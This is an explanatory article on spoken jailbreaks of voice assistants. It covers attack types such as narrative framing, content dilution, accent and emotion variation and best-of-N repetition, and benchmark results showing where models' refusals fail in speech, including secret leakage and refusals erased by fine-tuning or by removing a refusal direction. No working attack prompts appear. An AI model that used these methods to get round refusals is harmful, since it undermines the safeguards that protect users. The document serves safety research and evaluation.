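# Spoken jailbreaks of real-time voice assistants

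## What is a spoken jailbreak, and how does a voice assistant process speech?

A voice assistant is a program that people talk to and that answers aloud. Current ones, such as ChatGPT Voice, run on large language models, which learn to continue text or speech plausibly by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or stalking someone. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model give an answer that its rules forbid. A spoken jailbreak is one that somebody delivers as audible speech, without mathematically optimising the sound wave.

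OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (July 2026), which announced a new family of voice models, reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features like Voice and Dictation. Dictation only transcribes speech, so the number who hold live conversations must be smaller, but OpenAI gave no separate figure.

### Refusals, and how people get round them

Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests late in its development. After its first round of training, the model will continue almost any text, including a request for help in hurting someone, so developers train it further on conversations. They may write out harmful requests together with the refusals they want. They may also score the model's own replies and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring replies more likely. They include harmless requests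 too, because a model trained only to refuse will refuse everything. The trained model is likely to decline requests that resemble the ones in its training, rather than checking each request against a list of banned topics, and developers have to test how close the resemblance must be. Voice models are trained to refuse in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for that launch, describes training them to respond safely with the infrastructure that the company uses for its flagship models.

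A jailbreak exploits gaps in that tendency. The attacker changes the request so that the model gives the forbidden answer instead of refusing, without breaking into or altering the software. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, sorts the wordings into three types: literal attacks, which speak a known jailbreak prompt aloud; narrative framing, which puts the request inside a story or a role; and content dilution, which buries it among innocent material. An attack counts only if the answer is harmful. If the model continues the story but provides nothing usable, the attack has failed.

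An attacker needs only a voice, or a loudspeaker to play a recording, to attempt a spoken jailbreak. The attacker has no access to the model's weights or code, but can speak to the assistant through a microphone like any other customer, listen to the reply and try again. Security researchers call this black-box access. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need an account. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) offers the model to businesses for answering phone calls, including restaurant bookings and customer support, which people can make without an account.

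Unlike typing, speech also lets an attacker vary the delivery, which is how a sentence is said (its emotion, pace, pitch and loudness). The same request can sound pleading, whispered or bored. It can also be made in a different accent or language, or over the noise of a bar. Feng and colleagues place accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking style in an "acoustic layer" of attack, separate from the wording. Ordinary changes to a recording, such as speeding it up or adding background music, also count as spoken jailbreaks, unless they were computed to work against a particular model.

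Optimised adversarial noise is a different attack, in which a program calculates changes to the sound wave that push a target model towards a chosen output. A listener often would not notice these changes. Planted instructions also differ from spoken jailbreaks, because a third party hides commands in audio that the assistant will process, and the person using the assistant is the victim.

### One question, three designs

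Suppose a woman asks a voice assistant, "Can I take two of these tablets at once?" Her voice is shaking, the radio is on, and a child is talking in the next room. The microphone picks up all of this, but how much reaches the language model depends on how the company built the assistant.

The oldest of the three designs is the cascaded pipeline, a chain of three models that OpenAI used for the original ChatGPT Voice in 2023. The first, a speech-to-text model, writes down what she said. The transcript keeps her words, apart from transcription errors, but not her tone, so it reads the same whether she is calm or in tears. It also omits the pitch and timbre that could help identify her, so only her choice of words could hint at whether she is an adult or a child. The radio mostly disappears, though if the announcer is loud enough, his lines can end up in the transcript as if she had said them.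 The basic design passes on only words, though some transcription software can also label speakers or mark laughter.

Second, a text model takes the transcript and writes a reply, just as it would if she had typed the question. Third, a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. This model never receives her recording, so it cannot copy her voice.

Each stage adds delay. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), describes this delay and the loss of cues such as tone and pacing.

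Before the language model can start, a small separate model called the turn detector must also establish that she has finished talking. In a simple version, the detector sorts the incoming audio, slice by slice, into speech and silence. When speech stops, a timer starts. If she speaks again before it runs out, the timer resets; if she doesn't, the detector marks her turn as over and the system passes it along. If she pauses after "Can I take two of these" to read the label, a short timer makes the assistant interrupt her, but a long one makes every reply feel slow. Noise makes the problem worse, and OpenAI acknowledges that its silence-based detection could mistake background noise for the end of a turn.

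The second design, the turn-based speech-native model, keeps the detector but drops the transcript. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode works this way; Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* dates its launch to the summer of 2024. When the woman's turn ends, her recording goes into a single model, which converts the sound into a long series of numbers, processes them, and generates speech directly. The numbers carry her words, the shake in her voice, clues to her age and accent, and the sounds of the announcer and the child. Only testing can show whether the model uses any of this information in its answer, and whether it uses it well.

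Keeping the sound also allows some harms that have little to do with forbidden instructions. A model that receives a person's voice could use it to guess who she is. A model that generates sound directly might speak in a voice other than the preset ones its developer allows. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which covers the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, lists speaker identification and unauthorised voice generation among its key areas of risk. It also lists ungrounded inference, which means making claims about a speaker that the audio cannot support, such as claims about her intelligence or religion. In a cascade, the text model could still make wild guesses about her, but only from her wording.

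The third design removes the wait. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the name comes from telecom engineering. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live, its first full-duplex model in ChatGPT, on 8 July 2026. The model takes in audio continuously, even while it produces audio, and many times a second its output determines whether it speaks, keeps listening, pauses, interrupts or calls a tool. The audio path has no turn detector. If the woman stops halfway to read the label, the assistant can stay quiet or murmur "mhmm". This design can preserve everything that Advanced Voice Mode does, and it also preserves timing, including her hesitation and the moment when she talks over the reply. The microphone still picks up the radio and the child, but OpenAI reports that GPT-Live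 is better than its predecessor at focusing on the user's voice.

This newer design keeps two features of older systems, and both matter for working out where a refusal comes from. The first is the hand-off to text. GPT-Live holds the conversation, but for questions that need a web search or longer reasoning it calls on a second model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. In the version for developers, OpenAI describes this second model as a text model. So if the woman's question about the tablets needs a search, the shake in her voice is probably lost again at that point, unless the voice model describes it in words. The answer she hears may then reflect the safety training of two models, one that received her voice and one that worked from a written version of the conversation.

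ChatGPT's display, analytics and parts of its safety infrastructure still rely on conversations being split into separate messages, so a server has to divide up the continuous audio. According to Uberti and Malkani, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. It treats the newest message as provisional because its text, timing and even speaker may change as more speech arrives, and finalises it once one person has held the floor for long enough. The most reliable record of what somebody said is therefore available to a safety system only after they have said it, when the assistant may already be answering. OpenAI also checks speech going in and out during the conversation.

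GPT-Live has spread and changed quickly since July. OpenAI opened it to outside developers on 10 September 2026. An updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, reached paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and developers on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). Other companies build full-duplex models too. Block, the firm behind Square and Cash App, previewed one called Dessa in October 2026. According to Block's *Dessa* page, the company trained it on human speech alone, without text.

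At the July launch, ChatGPT users could still choose the older cascaded and turn-based versions, and many businesses had built phone agents as cascades. A result from one design may not apply to another, even when both products are called ChatGPT Voice.

### How researchers count successes

Most academic tests use audio language models, meaning language models that accept audio input, whether or not they answer in speech. The usual procedure is to take a fixed set of harmful requests, turn them into audio, play them to the model and have a judge (often another language model) mark each answer as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. In the notation of Feng and colleagues, slightly simplified:

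$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\tilde{x}_i, o_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $\tilde{x}_i$ is request number $i$ after the attacker has reworked it, and $o_i$ is the model's answer. $E$ equals 1 if the judge finds the answer unsafe and 0 if not. (Papers usually shorten the name to "ASR", which in speech research also stands for automatic speech recognition.)

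An assistant that refused everything would score a perfect zero on this measure and be useless. So careful studies also report the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses:

$$\text{benign refusal rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R(x_j, o_j)$$

This time the $m$ requests are harmless, and $R$ equals 1 when the system refuses. Feng and colleagues measured both rates on ten open-source models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in synthetic speech. With no jailbreak and no added defence, the models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of the harmful requests and refused 17.1% of the harmless ones.

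The number of tries matters as much as the trick. In a best-of-N test, the researchers make N versions of the same request and count a success if any one of them works. Suppose that each version has the same chance $p$ of working and that the tries are independent. All N fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The same attack on the same model can therefore look weak or alarming depending on how many tries are counted.

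In practice, the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose half the requests in a test have a 10% chance per try and the model will never answer the other half. The average chance is still 5%, but 20 tries succeed on only about 44% of requests, because repetition doesn't help with the second half. Applying the formula to an average therefore tends to overestimate the success rate, and a researcher who wants the true figure for 20 tries has to test each request 20 times.

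Best-of-N results are also easy to misread as evidence about voices. Feng and colleagues tried versions of each request that varied in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. At least one version worked for 45.8% of the requests, compared with 7.1% for plain speech. Some of that difference may come from the extra attempts rather than the way the requests sounded, since many models choose their words partly at random and can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Measuring the effect of the extra attempts requires a control in which the model gets the same plain recording N times.

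The single-try rate applies to an attacker who asks once and gives up, while the best-of-N rate is closer for one who keeps calling the same phone line.

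## Do refusals learned from text hold when the same request is spoken?

Refusals learned from text mostly hold in speech if the model is a good one. Researchers have tested this by having text-to-speech software read harmful requests aloud in an ordinary voice, with no added tricks. The commercial models in these tests refused almost as often in speech as in text. So did several newer open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) in comparisons from 2026. Some older open models did much worse. One gave harmful answers to about a tenth of the requests in text and more than half in speech.

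### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o

OpenAI published an early comparison in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o. The company converted its existing text safety tests to speech with its text-to-speech software, Voice Engine, and an automatic classifier applied the usual text rules to transcripts of GPT-4o's spoken answers. About 5% of answers were unsafe in the text tests and about 7% in the audio tests. GPT-4o wrongly refused 19% of harmless requests in text and 18% in audio, so it was not keeping its spoken answers safe by refusing more requests overall.

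OpenAI concluded that its safety training for text had carried over to audio. That seems fair, although the figures are so rounded that the true rise in unsafe answers could be anywhere from one to three percentage points.

OpenAI listed several weaknesses in the method. Text-to-speech software can garble its input, so a bad result may come from the software rather than the model. Mathematics, code and text that depends on its layout are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI avoided or rewrote such items. Synthetic speech also misses much of what occurs in real calls, including intonation, emotional tone, background noise and cross-talk, which OpenAI said could change the model's behaviour in practice. The classifier worked from a transcript, so it could not detect problems in the audio itself, such as a stray sound effect or an unexpected voice.

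More than 100 outside red teamers, testers recruited to make a model misbehave, covered some of that ground by working on GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. In the first phase, ten people tested early versions of the model in single-exchange conversations. Thirty then tested versions with some early safety measures, in both single-exchange and longer conversations. In another phase, 65 people tested near-final candidates through an internal tool. In the last phase, 65 people used Advanced Voice Mode in the iOS app, talking in real time as a customer would. OpenAI turned some of their findings into numerical tests. The 0.95 and 0.93, however, come from the older text tests, whose fixed requests were read aloud by a synthetic voice, so they don't measure how the model responds when a person tries to persuade it.

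### Open models did worse, but by how much?

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Is the Achilles’ Heel*, tested four open models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They converted 350 harmful questions into speech, asked each one five times, and used the model Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. They report an average attack success rate of 69.14% for the open models on spoken questions, counting a question as a success if any of its five answers was harmful. If each answer counts separately, the average is about 51%.

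The spoken questions also came with a typed instruction asking for detailed steps, and that instruction alone made the models more compliant. Qwen-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful answers to 7.5% of plain typed questions and 19.5% of typed questions with a similar instruction added. A fair comparison therefore has to include the instruction with both typed and spoken questions. Yang and colleagues also tested typed questions with the instruction, using the text models from which developers had built the audio models. The table shows the share of all answers that were harmful.

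| Model | Original text model, typed (%) | Audio model, typed (%) | Audio model, spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.1 | 19.5 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.1 | 10.9 | 28.1 |
| SALMONN-7B | 61.7 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| SALMONN-13B | 61.8 | 62.6 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not available | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Adding audio to the two Qwen models seems to have weakened their refusals even when questions were typed. On average, the rate of harmful answers to typed questions rose from 7.1% in the original text model to 15.2% in the audio models. Speaking the questions raised the rate to 42.4%, a much larger increase.

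The SALMONN models had few learned refusals to lose, because the developers of their text model, Vicuna, had not trained it for safety. Gemini almost never gave harmful answers in any condition. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because Google trained it on several kinds of input from the start, but they also note that Gemini has a separate safety filter. Outsiders can't tell how much of Gemini's resistance comes from the model itself.

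*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test. It covers 12 models, eight attacks and five defences, with 11,316 text samples and 245,355 audio samples (more than 1,000 hours). Most of this material is attacks. To compare text with plain speech, it uses 246 harmful requests, both typed and read aloud by Google's text-to-speech software. A version of GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5 (most unsafe), and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

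The average attack success rate was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech, but individual models differed greatly from the average. The last column of this table shows how many of 455 spoken multiple-choice general-knowledge questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Attack success, typed (%) | Attack success, spoken (%) | Spoken quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 | 27.3 |
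| VITA-1.0 | 12.6 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8 | 13.0 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8 | 3.3 | 88.6 |
| DiVA | 5.3 | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1 | 5.7 | 87.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7 | 19.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 | 44.2 |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.2 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 | 3.3 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1 | 27.2 | 9.7 |

LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 were far less safe in speech than in text, while SpeechGPT and Spirit LM appeared safer. The other models' average attack success rate was 12.1% for text and 13.7% for speech. GPT-4o-Audio's rate quadrupled in speech, but only from two successful requests to eight.

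Peng and colleagues report two different spoken rates for GLM-4-Voice, 19.5% and 26.4%, for what should be the same recordings. The discrepancy barely changes the overall average, but it matters for their explanation of the gap.

The studies also disagree about Qwen2-Audio. Yang and colleagues saw its harmful answers rise from 10.9% to 28.1% when requests were spoken, while Peng and colleagues saw almost no change. The two studies used different questions and judges. Yang and colleagues also told the model to give detailed steps and let it choose its words partly at random, whereas Peng and colleagues always took its most likely next word. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. A model's spoken refusal rate evidently depends on how researchers test it, even without a jailbreak attempt.

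Peng and colleagues also sorted the requests by topic. Hate and harassment had a fairly low average attack success rate, 41%, while misinformation was among the topics with higher rates. But these averages combine the plain spoken requests with all eight attacks, so they don't show which refusals hold when a request is simply spoken.

### A model can look safe because it didn't understand

Suppose somebody asks a voice model how to stalk a neighbour, and it replies with a paragraph about celery stalks. The judge correctly marks the answer as harmless, which lowers the attack success rate even though the model hasn't refused the request.

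This is probably what happened with SpeechGPT and Spirit LM. Typed requests got harmful answers from them 29.8% and 56.1% of the time, so neither was good at refusing. In speech the rates dropped, and so, it seems, did their grasp of the question. The quiz has four options, which means that guessing would score about 25%. SpeechGPT scored 3.3% and Spirit LM 9.7%, and Peng and colleagues attribute the apparent safety of both models to poor performance with audio. (A score below chance is possible because a reply that picks no option counts as wrong.)

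The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between failing to understand a request and refusing it. A model that understands only 30% of spoken requests and answers all of those scores 30%, the same as a model that understands every request and refuses 70% of them. Better speech recognition would make the first model more dangerous because it would answer more of the requests.

Quiz scores are also an imperfect measure of how well a model understands speech. SALMONN-13B scored 2.6% but gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the spoken requests, so it must have understood many of them. It may have scored low because it is bad at picking an option when told to. Yang and colleagues found a related problem in the smaller SALMONN model, whose harmful and harmless replies began with mostly the same words. It tried to answer nearly everything, and many of its "safe" replies were irrelevant. Qwen2-Audio's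 safe replies, by contrast, mostly began with explicit refusals such as "I'm sorry".

### Comparisons from 2026

The newer open models refuse harmful requests almost as often in speech as in text. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same harmful requests as text, clean speech, and speech with varied speakers and background sounds, in English and Chinese. It counted refusals directly and put incoherent replies in a separate category, which makes it harder for a model to score well by misunderstanding the request.

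In English, the refusal rates of three open model families, Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Mimo-Audio, changed by no more than one percentage point between text and clean speech, and stayed above 93%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, at 92.1% against 82.5% in text. GPT-4o-Audio refused 97.0% of the clean spoken requests, but it has no text score in this test. Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate in Chinese fell the most, from 89.1% for text to 84.7% for varied speech.

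Requests involving secrets were the exception. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, reformat, check or save details such as passwords and card numbers, and counted a leak if the secret appeared in the reply. Gemini 3 Pro leaked 23.9% of them in text and 77.7% in clean speech. Gemini 3 Flash leaked 68.5% in text and 89.8% in clean speech. The open models leaked most secrets either way, and slightly fewer in speech. Repeating a password that is already in the request is a milder failure than explaining how to make a weapon, but the result does show that refusals can carry over to speech for one kind of request and not for another. Gemini 3 Flash could usually recognise the secrets it leaked. On clean English speech, it correctly flagged 98.0% of the sensitive items in a separate yes-or-no test but leaked 88.8% when asked to handle them.

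*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 plain requests in text and speech on four open models and GPT-4o-Audio. The average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely differed, at 0.04 for text and 0.05 for speech. But the share of replies containing no refusal phrase (such as "I'm sorry") rose from 10% for text to 26% for speech. Many spoken requests therefore got a reply that didn't refuse in the usual words but didn't help much either. A researcher who only searched for refusal phrases would have reported that speech more than doubled the attack success rate.

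Some recent open models do not refuse reliably. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of the spoken harmful requests in their baseline test, while Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68% and Voxtral-Mini 60%. There are no rates for typed requests to compare with these figures, so speech may not be the cause of the lower rates. Still, the contrast between commercial models that keep their refusals in speech and open models that lose them no longer describes the field well, though it was a reasonable summary of the early tests.

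### How developers attach speech to a text model

Most open audio models began as text models. A text model splits writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to convert each one into a long list of numbers. Everything the model learned about refusing came from lists like these.

Chen and colleagues describe the usual way of adding audio to a language model, using Qwen2.5-Omni as their example. Software first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. An encoder, often one taken from transcription software, condenses the chart into a shorter series of features. A projector then converts the features into lists of numbers the same length as those that represent text, so that the language model can process both together.

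Training usually has two stages. In the first, developers keep the language model fixed and adjust the encoder and projector until they turn speech into numbers the model can use. In the second, they unfreeze the language model and train it on a mixture of text, audio and other data. Both stages reward predicting the right text, so they reward refusing a spoken request only if developers include such requests in the data, paired with refusals. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that the three open models they studied inherited all their refusals from text.

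The lookup table always gives a typed word the same numbers, but no two recordings of a word are identical, and the projector has to map them all close to the text version. Training can do this well enough for the model to answer everyday questions while harmful spoken requests still map outside the region that triggers refusals.

### Does speech land in the wrong place?

Yang and colleagues plotted the internal representations that models produced for harmful and harmless questions. In Qwen-Audio, harmful and harmless questions formed fairly distinct groups when typed but were mixed together when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, which refused more, the spoken groups were still separate, but the gap between them was narrower. Peng and colleagues saw more extreme mixing in LLaMA-Omni, where harmful and harmless spoken requests formed a single cluster.

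These plots fit the explanation, but they reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances. They also can't show that the mixing caused the harmful answers.

Peng and colleagues argue that whether refusals carry over to speech depends on how the model receives audio. LLaMA-Omni receives sound as continuous features. GLM-4-Voice cuts sound into 0.08-second pieces and converts each into one of a fixed set of codes, which it handles much like words. In their plots, typed and spoken requests to GLM-4-Voice overlap, and they conclude that such codes, along with training that interleaves audio and text, help refusals carry over.

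The evidence for this is thin. Qwen2-Audio uses continuous features too, and it had almost no gap in the same test. GLM-4-Voice's small gap depends on the 19.5% figure; with the 26.4% figure, the gap is nearly eight points. The models also differ in size, training data and underlying text model. Settling the question would require two versions of the same model that differ only in the audio connection.

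Chen and colleagues put the idea of distance into mathematical form. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the internal numbers that spoken and typed versions of the same requests produce. This is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. If $P_{\text{spoken}}$ and $P_{\text{typed}}$ are the probabilities of a harmful answer, then

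$$\left|P_{\text{spoken}} - P_{\text{typed}}\right| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

With $D = 0.02$, the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. With $D = 2$, the limit is 100 points, so any difference is possible. The paper's estimates of $D$ in Qwen2.5-Omni were large in the early layers (stages of processing) and smaller in the middle and later ones. For plain harmful requests, $D$ could fall below 2. A close match between speech and text lets jailbreaks written for text work aloud, which is the problem the paper's title refers to. The same inequality applies to refusals, so a close match should carry those over too.

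A small distance $D$ between speech and text guarantees similar behaviour, but behaviour may still be similar when $D$ is large. Chen and colleagues only measured this distance, so they did not test whether reducing it would restore lost refusals.

### Where spoken refusals come from

Foo and Lee did intervene. They used 588 harmful requests in synthetic speech, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. At a given layer they averaged the model's internal numbers for each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction, $r$, scaled to length 1. Then they removed from each internal state $x$ the part that lies along that direction:

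$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

In Qwen2.5-Omni, a score for how strongly the model leaned towards starting its answer with a refusal ("I'm sorry") instead of agreement ("Sure") averaged 6.85 on harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 of 28, then rescaling the result to its original length, lowered the score to −0.25. Doing the equivalent at the projector changed it by about 0.01. A direction calculated from typed requests alone had 99% as much effect on spoken ones.

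So this model seems to refuse spoken requests using mechanisms inherited from the text model, which is good evidence for how refusals carry over. The size of the effect is less certain. The harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so the direction partly reflects sentence form. With more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79. Changing a model's lean toward refusal also didn't always change its answer. The intervention turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's.

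The experiment also can't explain the worst failures. Foo and Lee left out LLaMA-Omni, the model with the biggest gap in *JALMBench*, because it had almost no refusals to remove.

### Further training can wear refusals away

Companies often train a finished model further on their own recordings for a particular job. Roh and colleagues tested how this affects refusals by training models on harmless spoken questions while leaving the audio encoder unchanged. They then played each model 520 harmful requests.

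Training on a random quarter of the harmless questions raised the attack success rate from 7.7% to 13.9% for Audio Flamingo 3, from 0.2% to 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 4.6% to 5.4% for Kimi-Audio. When the researchers instead picked the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests, Kimi-Audio's rate reached 87.1%. This was the most extreme result, and most of the others were far lower.

Roh and colleagues believe that the models could still recognise harmful requests and had only stopped refusing them. This is supported by their finding that a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the rates for the worst-affected models back to near zero on this test. Their internal measurements are weaker support, at least for Qwen2.5-Omni, because they defined its refusal signal by comparing 519 refusals with the only harmful answer the original model had given.

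The experiment starts with models that already refuse spoken requests, so it shows how a company's model could later lose those refusals, but not why some models never had them. Training on audio also doesn't always weaken refusals more than training on text. Audio Flamingo 3's attack success rate rose to 20.2% after training on recordings of one set of questions, but fell to 2.1% after training on written transcripts of the same questions. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose to 9.4% with the recordings and to 16.4% with the transcripts.

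## Is an assistant safer if it turns speech into text first?

A cascaded pipeline isn't reliably safer than a speech-native model. Its language model receives only text, so refusals don't have to carry over to speech. But when researchers compared the designs, the language model's training affected refusals much more than whether the assistant used a transcriber. A transcript also leaves out cues that can decide whether an answer is safe, such as a child's voice, although several of the speech-native models tested so far mostly ignore those cues too.

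### The case for a transcript

A company that has already trained and tested a text model can put it behind a transcriber and keep its refusals. A pleading tone can't sway the model, and an accent matters only if it causes a wrong word. The transcript also discards most of the detail in the sound wave, which is where optimised adversarial noise does its work. An article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), describes speech as a continuous signal that makes such tampering easier to hide. (The transcriber is a trained model too, so an attacker could target that instead.)

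Text is also easier to moderate. A cascade transcribes the user's whole turn before the language model starts, so a filter can check it first. The company can also block any sentence of the written reply before the synthetic voice reads it aloud, and keep a log of both sides. A cascade loses part of this advantage if it saves time by reading the first sentence aloud while the model is still writing the second.

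Finally, a transcript leaves out voices and background sounds, which can prevent discrimination. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues gave models pairs of first-person accounts with identical words but different voices or background sounds. They then asked questions that invited the model to prefer one speaker, such as who was more likely to be a criminal. A fair answer treated the two alike or declined to choose. On English questions about criminality, Gemini 3 Pro answered fairly 97.3% of the time when typed text stated people's demographic traits, but only 27.9% of the time when the difference was in the sound. The language model in a basic cascade would receive two identical accounts, distinguishable only by their order. Some of the unfair answers may be random guesses, but several models leaned towards common stereotypes more than chance would explain.

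### What a transcript gets wrong

Researchers usually measure transcription with the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words the person said, $S$ is the number the software replaced with a wrong word, $D$ is the number it dropped and $I$ is the number it added.

*AHELM* (Lee, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 audio language models and three cascades, each of which joined an OpenAI transcriber to the text version of GPT-4o. On recordings with added noise, the cascades had word error rates between 4.6% and 5.3%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three, at 3.9%, while the December 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio reached 45.1%. Some speech-native models score worse on this test because they add comments to the transcript, so the scores may overstate the gap in understanding. Still, noise seems a weak argument against cascades, since speech-native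 models are often worse at making out the words.

A word error rate of 5% can still matter. If errors were independent, a 12-word request would be transcribed perfectly only about 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$), though in practice errors cluster in difficult recordings and most do no harm. The word error rate also counts a lost "don't" the same as a lost "the". Losing "don't" could make a cry for help look like a request for instructions, and mishearing a drug's name could make a dangerous question look harmless, but the word error rate doesn't measure how often either happens.

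Natural conversation caused more problems than noise did. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's two newer transcribers often left out part of the dialogue in sitcom clips, where people took turns and sometimes paused for a long time. The older Whisper-1 could capture all the words but didn't identify the speakers. A safety filter that reads an incomplete transcript would miss the omitted dialogue, and so would anyone who checked the log later.

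Losing the speaker's tone matters less than one might expect, at least for some emotions. The three cascades came near the top of the emotion tests in *AHELM*, although their language model received only text. They did best on single lines from the sitcom *Friends*, where the words often make the feeling clear. They ranked in the lower half on sarcasm, which depends more on delivery. A transcript would therefore probably preserve a caller's distress if she described it, but not if her voice shook while she asked an ordinary question about tablets.

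### Cascades and speech-native models on the same requests

Lee and colleagues also measured refusals, using recordings from earlier research on jailbreaking GPT-4o's voice mode. They tested each system once on each recording, with random word choice turned off. The table shows all the OpenAI systems and a selection of the others.

| System | Design | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (December 2024) | Speech-native | 99.4 |
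| GPT-4o mini Transcribe + GPT-4o | Cascade | 98.9 |
| Whisper-1 + GPT-4o | Cascade | 98.9 |
| GPT-4o Audio (October 2024) | Speech-native | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe + GPT-4o | Cascade | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | Speech-native | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Speech-native | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | Speech-native | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Speech-native | 51.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | Speech-native | 26.1 |
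| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Speech-native | 25.0 |

Refusal rates group by developer rather than splitting between cascades and speech-native models. They differ by less than three percentage points among OpenAI's systems, with or without a transcriber, but by more than 74 points among speech-native models. The later of the two Gemini 1.5 Pro versions, released four months after the earlier one, refused about half as often. Most of this variation must come from something other than the broad design, and safety training is the obvious candidate.

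The test can't settle whether transcribing speech first makes an assistant safer, though. All three cascades used GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show how a cascade performs with a text model that refuses less. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Audio are also separate models, so the comparison varies more than the presence of a transcriber. Every OpenAI system also refused nearly everything, which left little room for a difference to show. The published rates are all consistent with a set of 180 recordings, and if that was its size, 97.8% and 99.4% are three answers apart.

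OpenAI may also have prepared for these particular requests, which came from published research on its own product. Lee and colleagues suggest that the company may have patched the weakness. A later result makes this more plausible. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio on a different set of single-message jailbreaks, spoken in English, it refused only 20.2% of them. The requests and judges differed, so patching isn't the only possible explanation, but GPT-4o's near-perfect score doesn't extend to jailbreaks in general.

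A low refusal score also doesn't mean that a model gave harmful answers, since it may have answered harmlessly without refusing. The example printed in *AHELM* is a plain question about removing watermarks from copyrighted images, with no story around it, and is much milder than a question about weapons. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused only 30.6% of the requests in this test, yet it rarely gave harmful answers to plain spoken requests in the 12-model comparison described earlier. The tests ran between February and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced most of these models.

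### The same jailbreaks, typed and spoken

A cleaner comparison keeps the model the same and changes only whether the input is spoken or typed. Wang and colleagues did this with jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request in a single message, for instance through role-play. The typed results give some idea of how a cascade built on the same model would behave if its transcriber made no mistakes.

| Model | Attack success in English, typed (%) | Attack success in English, spoken (%) |
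|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.4 | 52.3 |
| Mimo-Audio | 77.5 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 56.4 | 55.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 22.0 | 36.7 |

Typing made the attack more successful on four of these five models, and on all five in Chinese, though only barely on Kimi-Audio. A cascade may well keep the text model's refusals unchanged, but it is also open to text jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues think that models try harder to be helpful in text, where they write longer and more detailed unsafe answers, and that they fall back on short refusals more often in speech. If they are right, putting a transcriber in front of Gemini 3 Flash could make it easier to jailbreak.

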